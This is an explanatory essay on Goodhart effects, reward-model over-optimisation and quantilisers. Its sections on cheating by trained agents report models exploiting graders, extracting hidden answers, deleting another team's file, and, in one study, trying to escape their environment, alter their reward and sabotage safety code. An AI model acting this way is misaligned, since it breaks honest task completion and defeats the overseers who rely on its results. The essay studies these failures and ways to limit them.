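A score often covers only some of the things its designers care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens to the rest. In one example, a content recommender's designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, but the score counts only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the squares of the four features can't add up to more than 100.

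Suppose the recommender starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of the other two features, and an optimiser then raises the score step by step:

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades are good because they sacrifice a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. As the optimiser continues, the same gain in revenue and engagement requires a larger sacrifice. The last step raises the score by 1 per cent and lowers the true value by about 12 per cent.

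The general model assumes that true value rises with every feature, that every feature uses up some of a limited resource, and that the score rises with each feature it counts. If the optimiser settles at one outcome, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. That may be harmless if the lowest level isn't very bad. To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions:

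- A large enough change to the world in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

Then, for any level of true value, however low, some floor for the omitted feature lets the optimiser end below that level. They show that diminishing returns are enough for the first condition when value and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The value gained per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as a feature grows, and raising a feature must always use some minimum amount of resource.

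A reader commenting on Thomas and Kwa's article called this result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model excludes changes that improve one feature without making others worse. Such changes are common in practice. The objection is strongest for weak optimisation, when a system still has waste to remove. It matters less once the optimiser has used up these changes and can raise the score only by making another feature worse.

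The same distinction applies to someone choosing from a list. At low and middle ranks, options may differ mainly in overall quality, so those with higher scores are also better on the features the score omits. Near the top, options may differ mainly in what they sacrifice for a higher score. In that case, g rises through most of the ranking and then falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when mild optimisation is safe, though they don't study random selection. If the score covers the features with the highest value per unit of resource, and the optimiser sacrifices other features only to improve those, small gains in the score also raise true value. If the optimiser can also sacrifice features needlessly, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

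A score can also go wrong by rewarding something that is only a means to the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching the goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct everywhere except at one intermediate stage, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at that stage permanently, because a small reward at every step adds up to more than a rare large one. A score's average error over the base distribution is therefore a poor predictor of the harm strong optimisation can do.

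### The four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures by cause into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. Knowing the type isn't always enough to tell whether softer selection will help.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. If the errors are normal and of equal size, softer selection only reduces the value obtained. The heavy-tailed errors in Thomas and Kwa's analysis are also regressional, but with them moderate selection beats strong selection. Identifying the error as noise therefore doesn't show whether stronger selection is harmful, because that also depends on the noise's tails.

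In an extremal effect, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The worthless top 5 per cent is a simple case. Softer selection is most likely to help here, because it takes more of its picks from ranks where the score still works. It won't help if the bad region is so large, or the options in it so harmful, that picks from it still outweigh the gains elsewhere.

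Causal effects arise when the chooser's action breaks the relationship between the score and the goal. Someone who plans a picnic for the day with the highest barometer reading will probably get good weather, but turning the needle by hand raises the reading without changing the weather. Choosing among existing options doesn't cause this problem, so even if g rises all the way to the top, it can't be used to predict what will happen when someone acts on the score directly. Pushing the needle more gently wastes less effort but doesn't improve the weather, so the remedy is to act on whatever causes the goal.

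An adversarial effect comes from other agents whose goals differ from the chooser's. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in a competition come from people who game the score, and all of their entries reach the top. A random draw from the top tenth picks a gamed entry 10 per cent of the time, while best-of-300 picks one 95 per cent of the time. Soft selection helps as long as gamed entries stay rare. If the gamers notice the rule and submit enough entries to make up a tenth of the total, the top tenth will contain only gamed entries. Manheim said, in reply to criticism under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work.

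| Error type | Visible sign | Expected effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error of equal size | The gap between score and true value widens, but higher scorers are still better on average | Steady gain; softness costs value |
| Independent error with a heavier tail than the true values | A few scores are far above the rest, and those options prove ordinary when someone measures them again independently | Gain, then loss back towards the base average but not below it |
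| Independent error that is larger for some options | The least reliable scores dominate the top | Gain, sometimes with a dip on the way; correcting the scores helps more than softness |
| Important features missing from the score | Top scorers do unusually badly on what the score leaves out | Gain, then loss, possibly to below the base average |
| Breakdown at extreme scores | Top scorers look unlike ordinary options, and their true value drops sharply | Gain, then loss, possibly to far below the base average |
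| Someone acts on the score directly | The score rises after the action, but the true value doesn't | No gain from pushing harder, and a loss if the action is costly |
| Other people game the score | Suspicious options become more common near the top once the rule is known | Loss that grows as they adapt; softness helps only while gamed options are rare |
| Score opposed to the true objective | True value falls as score rank rises, even among ordinary options | Steady loss; no selection is best |

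## Evidence of over-optimisation and reward hacking

An experimenter can test whether a proxy score used in practice misleads near the top of its ranking by selecting at several strengths and recording the picks' average proxy score and average true value each time. The true value must come from a measurement that played no part in the selection. The sign of over-optimisation is that average true value starts to fall as selection gets stronger. A gap between the two averages isn't enough to show it, because the optimizer's curse alone produces one.

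For best-of-n, an experimenter can estimate both curves from one pool of N answers per prompt, ranked by the proxy. For each n up to N, the experimenter averages the true value of the top-ranked answer over every possible subset of n answers. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The lowest-scoring answer ranks first in none of them, the next in one, the third in two and the highest in three, so their true values get weights of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. When n equals N, only the highest-scoring answer counts, so the estimate depends on a single answer per prompt and the experimenter needs many prompts to make it reliable.

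### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring true value from human preferences is expensive because the preferences are noisy, the effects are small and a curve needs many points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, replaced human judges with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs.

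They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the gold scores of the results. They did this in two ways: by best-of-n, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Write R for the gain in gold score over the base average, and d for the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted best were

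best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base average at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Suppose a particular proxy peaks at n = 100. The formula then gives:

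| Draws (n) | KL divergence | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 74% |
| about 5 million | 14.5 | 0% |

If real curves have this shape, drawing ten times too many answers loses only 8 per cent of the available gain, and drawing ten times too few loses 14 per cent. Such errors do much less harm here than in the example where the top 5 per cent of options were worthless.

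The best-of-n formula is well supported within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The proxy's own scores grew roughly in line with d, but no simple formula fitted them well enough to extrapolate. The gold formula can't hold for arbitrarily large d, because it falls without limit, whereas a fixed gold model can give answers of limited length only a bounded range of scores.

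Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores bent downwards more slowly. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

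The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters scored higher before selection than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same amount of improvement or over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing different methods, though it is reasonable for comparing settings of the same method.

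Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal effects, since independent, normally distributed errors of equal size wouldn't have produced one. They suggest that a reward model may learn from ordinary answers to score longer ones higher, and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

They also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimisation. Splitting the same total distance into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

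### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The gold model stands in for the true objective, so the experiment can't detect any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. Human judges make mistakes that a reward model may copy, and Gao and colleagues mention the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the gold and proxy models both overrate a certain kind of answer, selection will favour that answer and both scores will rise, so the measured peak may come later than the real one. This is a serious possibility because both models had the same architecture and the proxy learned entirely from the gold model's labels.

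The absolute position of the peak is therefore hard to apply to human preferences. The general rise and fall is better supported, because it also appeared on the maths problems in *From Curiosity to Caution*, where checking an answer doesn't require a gold model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data, a question Gao and colleagues had left unsettled. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √(ln M).

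They derive this pattern from a model in which true values are normal with standard deviation σ. No selection rule with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving K applies even to a chooser with perfect knowledge. For best-of-100 it comes to 2.69 standard deviations, slightly above the 2.51 that perfect scores would achieve. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the chooser knows nothing about the rest. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would lift this limit only from 3.77 to 5.16 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data would therefore buy 37 per cent more.

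Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a chooser allows should grow in proportion to ln(pM). Their limit levels off beyond that point and doesn't fall. To show that a chooser can get near the limit, they use a proxy that is a corrected estimate of the kind Smith and Winkler recommend, so stronger selection by it does no harm. Any decline in practice comes from proxies that fall short of this corrected estimate.

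The experiments support slow growth strongly and the exact formula less strongly. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and growth in proportion to M explained 57 per cent. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted that proxy's results slightly better. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted the results for the two larger proxies better. Softmax weighting gave almost the same fits as best-of-n, so the benefit of extra data grew just as slowly under the softer rule. These fits don't test the shape of the decline after the peak. The researchers also didn't use human labels or train the language model against the proxy.

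### Cheating by trained agents

Agents that write and run code are scored by an automatic grader, which checks whether the program passes its tests or the final answer matches a stored one. The agent can often access the grader as well as the task. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development, and have begun to encounter reward hacking as a result. It adds that evaluators also have to look for loopholes in their own tasks.

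METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, found reward hacking when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model tries to improve its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

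| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it hasn't done, while counting it as failure may penalise the model on tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence that the model wasn't far more capable than its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

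This is evidence of reward hacking, but it doesn't trace an over-optimisation curve, because METR tested one finished model and didn't vary how strongly OpenAI had trained it. Models can also cheat without misunderstanding the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described earlier models that cheated on METR's tasks even though, when asked, they disavowed cheating and showed they knew users didn't want it.

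*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which each one cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its rates at the low end included 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the tracker, lists rates at the high end of 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

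Small differences between these rates mean little, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8 per cent. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to explain this way, and Google's three models also differ widely from one another. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in current agents, although the rates alone don't show why some cheat less.

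The test also defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is closer to the case where the score omits important features than to tampering with the scorer.

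Other tests give very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent among 13 models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists some much higher rates. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of a METR benchmark. The software company Cursor used a second model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of coding problems. According to this review, Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. A cheating rate describes a model on a particular set of tasks, so it can't predict how often the model will cheat on other tasks.

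The rates also depend on how well the evaluators detect cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared several ways to detect it in coding tasks. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, is less confident in judges, whether human or machine, and plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. This makes detection more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent that finds a different flaw could still escape notice.

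### Selecting and training

Best-of-n sampling and training both favour high-scoring outputs, but they pose different risks. Best-of-n selects from the outputs of a fixed model, while training changes what the model produces, and each round starts from the previous round's result.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy and outscores every answer that does not. Best-of-10 returns such an answer about once in 1,000 choices, and this rate stays constant because the model never changes. Now suppose a developer trains the model to imitate its own best-of-10 picks and repeats this with each new model. If the imitation is perfect, the exploit makes up 0.1 per cent of answers after one round, 1 per cent after two, 10 per cent after three, 63 per cent after four and almost all of them after five. Five rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to one best-of-100,000 on the original model,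 even though the developer never draws more than ten answers at a time.

So part of the difference is that training needs less compute to select very strongly. Training can also change a model's behaviour on tasks it wasn't trained on, which picking from a list can't do. A model rewarded for exploiting loopholes in some tasks may start searching for them in others.

ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's real training environments in which they had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape from its test environment, attack outside systems and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did these things to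 a comparable degree. The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the training caused the change.

The study used a high concentration of loopholes, so it doesn't show how much harm a few faulty tasks do in ordinary training. But faulty tasks are common. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments that spring, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including broken tasks, wrong settings and reward hacking.

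Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* describes a milder case from February 2026. A model learned to pile up caveats because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the environment before resuming training.

The evidence on how far learned cheating spreads is less clear. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* summarises the August study, which it attributes to Richard Qi and colleagues. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the deliberately trained model behaved no worse than the ordinary one. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that a grader would mark its work and making the grader clearly visible.

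In an earlier Anthropic experiment, reported in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive users about its goals and to sabotage code for safety research. This other misbehaviour increased when the training instructions strictly forbade reward hacking and fell sharply when they allowed it.

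Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the August study as early research into the origins of misalignment. The company had previously disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

### Choosing among the outputs of a model that cheats

The best-of-n experiments are directly relevant to soft selection at the moment of choice, because the options come from a fixed model and only the selection rule varies. They show that selecting less strongly can give better results. In most of them, though, the weaker selection was best-of-n with fewer draws, so they don't show that picking at random from the top of the list would do better than a well-chosen n.

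The findings on trained agents matter to a chooser in another way. They describe the base distribution that the chooser starts from. Suppose someone runs an agent several times on the same task and selects among the runs by the grader's score, and that every cheating run outscores every honest one. The table gives the chance that the selected run is a cheating one, for three of the Gray Swan rates:

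| Cheating rate of the agent | No selection | Best-of-10 | Random draw from the top tenth | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.8% | 8% | 8% | 55% |
| 8.0% | 8.0% | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 62.8% | 62.8% | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

As with the gamed competition entries, a random draw from the top tenth is far safer than best-of-100 when cheating is rare. When 8 per cent of runs involve cheating, the draw is worse than best-of-10, because cheating runs fill most of the top tenth, while a sample of ten runs may well include none. At 62.8 per cent, even an unselected run is more likely than not to involve cheating, so no rule that favours high scores can help. The chooser then needs a grader that the agent can't exploit, or an agent that cheats less.

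## Sampling from the top-scoring fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016 for choosers who have an imperfect score and don't know which options it overrates. MIRI quotes her example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser limits how much more often the agent can take an action than people already do. If human traders very rarely do things that crash the market, such actions stay fairly rare under the quantiliser, even if they all have top scores.

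### How the rule works

A quantiliser needs a base distribution over the options, a score for each option and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the options by score and selects from the top down until the selected options' base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of these options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last option would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.

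Suppose there are five trading plans, and the chooser knows how often human traders follow each. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks as follows:

| Plan | Score | Base probability | Part inside the top tenth | Probability under the quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| B | 8 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| C | 7 | 8% | 3% | 30% |
| D | 5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 3 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

B is the most likely pick even though A scores higher, because traders follow B more often. A and B become ten times as likely as before, and C becomes nearly four times as likely. At q = 1 the rule copies the traders, which researchers call imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches always picking A.

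MIRI presents quantilisation as a precise version of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Satisficing alone would let an agent always pick the strangest acceptable plan. A quantiliser has to choose among the acceptable plans in roughly the same proportions as people do.

When there are too many options to rank, a chooser can approximate the rule by sampling. Draw N options from the base distribution, keep the qN with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. This preserves the limit on each option's probability. An option with base probability b appears bN times in the sample on average, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the probability of picking that option is at most b/q.

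A small sample lowers the average score. If scores range evenly from 0 to 100, an exact 0.1-quantiliser averages 95, picking at random from the top ten of 100 samples averages 94.6, and taking the top one of ten averages 90.9. The last method is best-of-10, so best-of-n is the crudest approximation to a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

### A limit on hidden cost

An option's hidden cost is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value. Assume for now that the score never underrates an option, so no hidden cost is negative. Write b(a) for the base probability of option a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser and c(a) for its hidden cost. Since Q(a) is at most b(a)/q for every option,

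Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) × c(a)

The left-hand side is the average hidden cost of the quantiliser's picks, and the sum on the right is the same average over the base distribution. If that base average is k, the picks' average hidden cost is at most k/q, so their average true value is at least their average score minus k/q. The chooser needs an estimate of k, but doesn't need to know which options carry the cost.

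Suppose the forecast profits of traders' plans are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. The forecasts leave out damage to the market, which averages $1,000 per plan.

| q | Average forecast profit | Highest possible average damage | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

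Out of a thousand plans, the one with the highest forecast might be the only harmful one, causing 1,000 units of damage. A 0.1-quantiliser picks this plan in about one of every 100 decisions, so the damage averages 10 units per decision. A 0.001-quantiliser picks it every time, so the damage is 1,000 units per decision.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls quantilisation risky because lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until a possibly sudden failure. In this example, going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 would raise the average forecast by about 5 per cent and the possible damage tenfold.

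The limit applies to a single decision, and MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. It is also a worst case, so the actual damage may be far lower. If every plan did exactly 1 unit of damage, a quantiliser would cause 1 unit at any q.

A quantiliser reaches the limit when all the hidden cost lies inside the top fraction, as in the earlier example where each option's score equals its rank and the top 5 per cent of options are worthless. Hidden cost averages about 0.049 over the base distribution, so the average for a 0.1-quantiliser's picks is at most ten times that, or 0.49. Their average score is 0.95, which guarantees an average true value of at least 0.95 − 0.49 = 0.46, and their actual average equals this minimum.

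### In what sense the rule is optimal

Suppose the chooser requires that the average hidden harm never exceed 1/q times its base value, whichever options carry the harm. Then no option's probability can exceed 1/q times its base probability, because that option might carry all the hidden harm. For example, if a rule picked plan A 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, and only A carried hidden harm, the average harm would be 1.5 times its base value.

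A quantiliser gets the highest average score possible under this cap. It starts at the top of the ranking and gives each option as much probability as the cap allows, until the probabilities add up to 1. This gives Taylor's optimality result, that no other rule with the same worst-case limit on hidden cost has a higher average score.

Like a 0.1-quantiliser, best-of-10 makes no option more than ten times as likely as before, though on a long list the very highest scorers come close to that limit. Its average score on the trading plans is 90.9, so it guarantees 80.9, compared with 85 for the quantiliser.

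A method with a weaker guarantee can still give a better result. When the top 5 per cent of options are worthless, best-of-10 guarantees only 0.42 but yields 0.52, more than the quantiliser's 0.46. Best-of-10 returns a worthless option 40 per cent of the time, and the quantiliser does so 50 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on capping how much more likely each option can become. A quantiliser makes every option in the top fraction (apart from one at the cut-off) 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its KL divergence on a long list is ln(1/q). For q = 0.1 that is 2.30, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. Getting the highest average score for a given KL divergence would require a different rule.

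### When the score can also underrate options

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true value as the score plus a hidden value, which is positive when the score leaves out benefits and negative when it leaves out harms. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and the chooser knows only that the hidden value averages at least −k over them. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the score, but must then show it in the demonstrations.

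The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how far hidden value can go in each direction. The table applies Carey's theorems to the trading plans, with k = 1 and so many plans that each one is extremely rare:

| Limits on hidden value | Imitation | 0.1-quantiliser | Maximising the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, no lower limit | 49 | 85 | no guarantee |
| Never above 5, no lower limit | 49 | 40 | no guarantee |
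| Never below −20, no upper limit | 49 | 75 | 80 |
| Never below −60, no upper limit | 49 | 35 | 40 |
| No limits | 49 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

If hidden value can't exceed some number c, a quantiliser guarantees at least its average score minus (k + (1 − q) × c)/q. With c = 0, this is Taylor's result. A higher c weakens the guarantee, because hidden benefits lower in the ranking could offset larger hidden losses at the top. With c = 5, the lower 90 per cent of plans could each be worth 5 more than their forecasts and the top tenth 55 less, and the base average of hidden value would still be −1.

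A larger q gives a better guarantee in that case. With c = 5, a 0.35-quantiliser guarantees about 70. Carey shows that some quantiliser always has the best guarantee when hidden value has only an upper limit, but that quantiliser may have q = 1. In this example, imitation is best once c reaches 49.

The result is different when losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. Suppose a plan's true value can be at most 20 below its forecast. Plans outside the top fraction could have hidden benefits so large that every plan inside it falls the full 20 short of its forecast without pulling the base average below −1. Randomising within the top fraction then gives no protection, so the chooser may as well take the plan with the highest forecast and accept the possible loss. If the limit is 60 instead, imitation has a better guarantee than either randomising or taking the highest forecast.

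Carey's formal optimality theorem for this case is too strong as stated. It puts every strategy's guarantee below both the imitator's and the maximiser's, which contradicts the guarantee the paper has just proved for the better of the two. The proof does support the weaker claim that no strategy's guarantee can exceed that one's, which is enough to rule out any advantage for a quantiliser with q between 0 and 1.

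Many real errors probably have limits in both directions. If hidden value lies between −20 and 0, a 0.1-quantiliser still guarantees 85 on the trading plans, while maximising guarantees 80. If it lies between −5 and 0, maximising guarantees 95. Quantilisation is therefore most useful when a few options could be far worse than they look and none could be much better.

When hidden value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the demonstrators exactly has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some option more often than they do and another less often. The first could have hugely negative hidden value and the second hugely positive, with no effect on the demonstrators' average. MIRI reports Taylor's related finding that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. For example, if half of what people do causes immense unrecorded good and the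 other half immense unrecorded harm, copying people preserves the balance, but selecting by a score may not.

This negative result applies when the chooser knows only the net average of hidden value. If the chooser instead knows that the average size of the error, ignoring sign, is at most k over the base distribution, then the average size of the error among the quantiliser's picks is at most k/q, by the same argument as for hidden cost. This guarantee holds even if individual errors have no limit in either direction. Someone who measures true values on a sample of the base distribution should therefore record the average size of the errors as well as their net average, although a sample can still miss rare, enormous errors.

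### Carey's three environments

Carey tested quantilisers on modified versions of three standard simulations. In each, the agent's score differed from the true objective:

| Environment | True objective | Score | What an agent trained on the score did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley quickly | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
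| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Average forward lean of the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score highly without trapping the ball between two bumpers | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked human demonstrations by score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the score.

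In all three environments, the reinforcement learning agent scored high on the proxy but poorly on the true objective. The quantilisers did better on the true objective, even in Mountain Car and Hopper, where hidden value is unbounded and quantilisation has no guarantee.

Quantilisation compared less favourably with imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q didn't do much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the baselines that maximised the score.

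Hopper was a favourable case because leaning forward was correlated with better movement in the human demonstrations. The score was therefore useful within the range of human behaviour and misleading only beyond it. In Mountain Car, a smaller q raised the score, but the quantilisers still did worse than imitation on the true objective. This is consistent with over-optimisation, although the quantilisers also had less training data.

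The shortage of data could explain much of the result in Video Pinball, the only environment where the theory gives quantilisation a guarantee. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the top 1 per cent contains about four. A smaller q didn't clearly raise even the game's own score, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the better games in their training data. The guarantee applies to an exact draw from the top fraction, so a network that imitates those games badly may fall short of it.

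The experiments were small, with only five training runs per setting. The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q it tested. The methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results section reports values down to 0.01. The experiments show that limiting selection can avoid the failures of an unrestrained optimiser. They are much weaker evidence that ranking the demonstrations by an imperfect score is worthwhile, because plain imitation usually did as well or better.

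### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a different guarantee for reinforcement learning agents. Their agent moves between situations, or states, and observes a reward in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

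If any pattern of reward corruption is possible, no agent can protect itself well. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove that in this case every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

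Their quantiliser first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The cut-off is thus a reward level instead of a fraction q, and the base distribution gives every state the same probability. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the guarantee needs these assumptions:

- At most a share ε of the states is corrupt.
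- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state it likes.
- High true rewards are common. For every x between 0 and 1, at most a share x of the states has a true reward below x, so at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

With δ = 1 − √ε, the agent's long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √ε)²

In Everitt and colleagues' example, at most 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, so δ is 0.968. At least 3.2 per cent of the states have a true reward of at least δ, so at most about one in 32 qualifying states is corrupt. The agent therefore has a probability of at least 0.968 of getting a reward of at least 0.968. Its expected reward is at least about 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

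The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common. The upper bound on regret is 0.19 when 1 per cent of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10 per cent are. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real agents typically can't stay in any state they choose. Their version of the guarantee for agents that must keep moving can have a much weaker bound.

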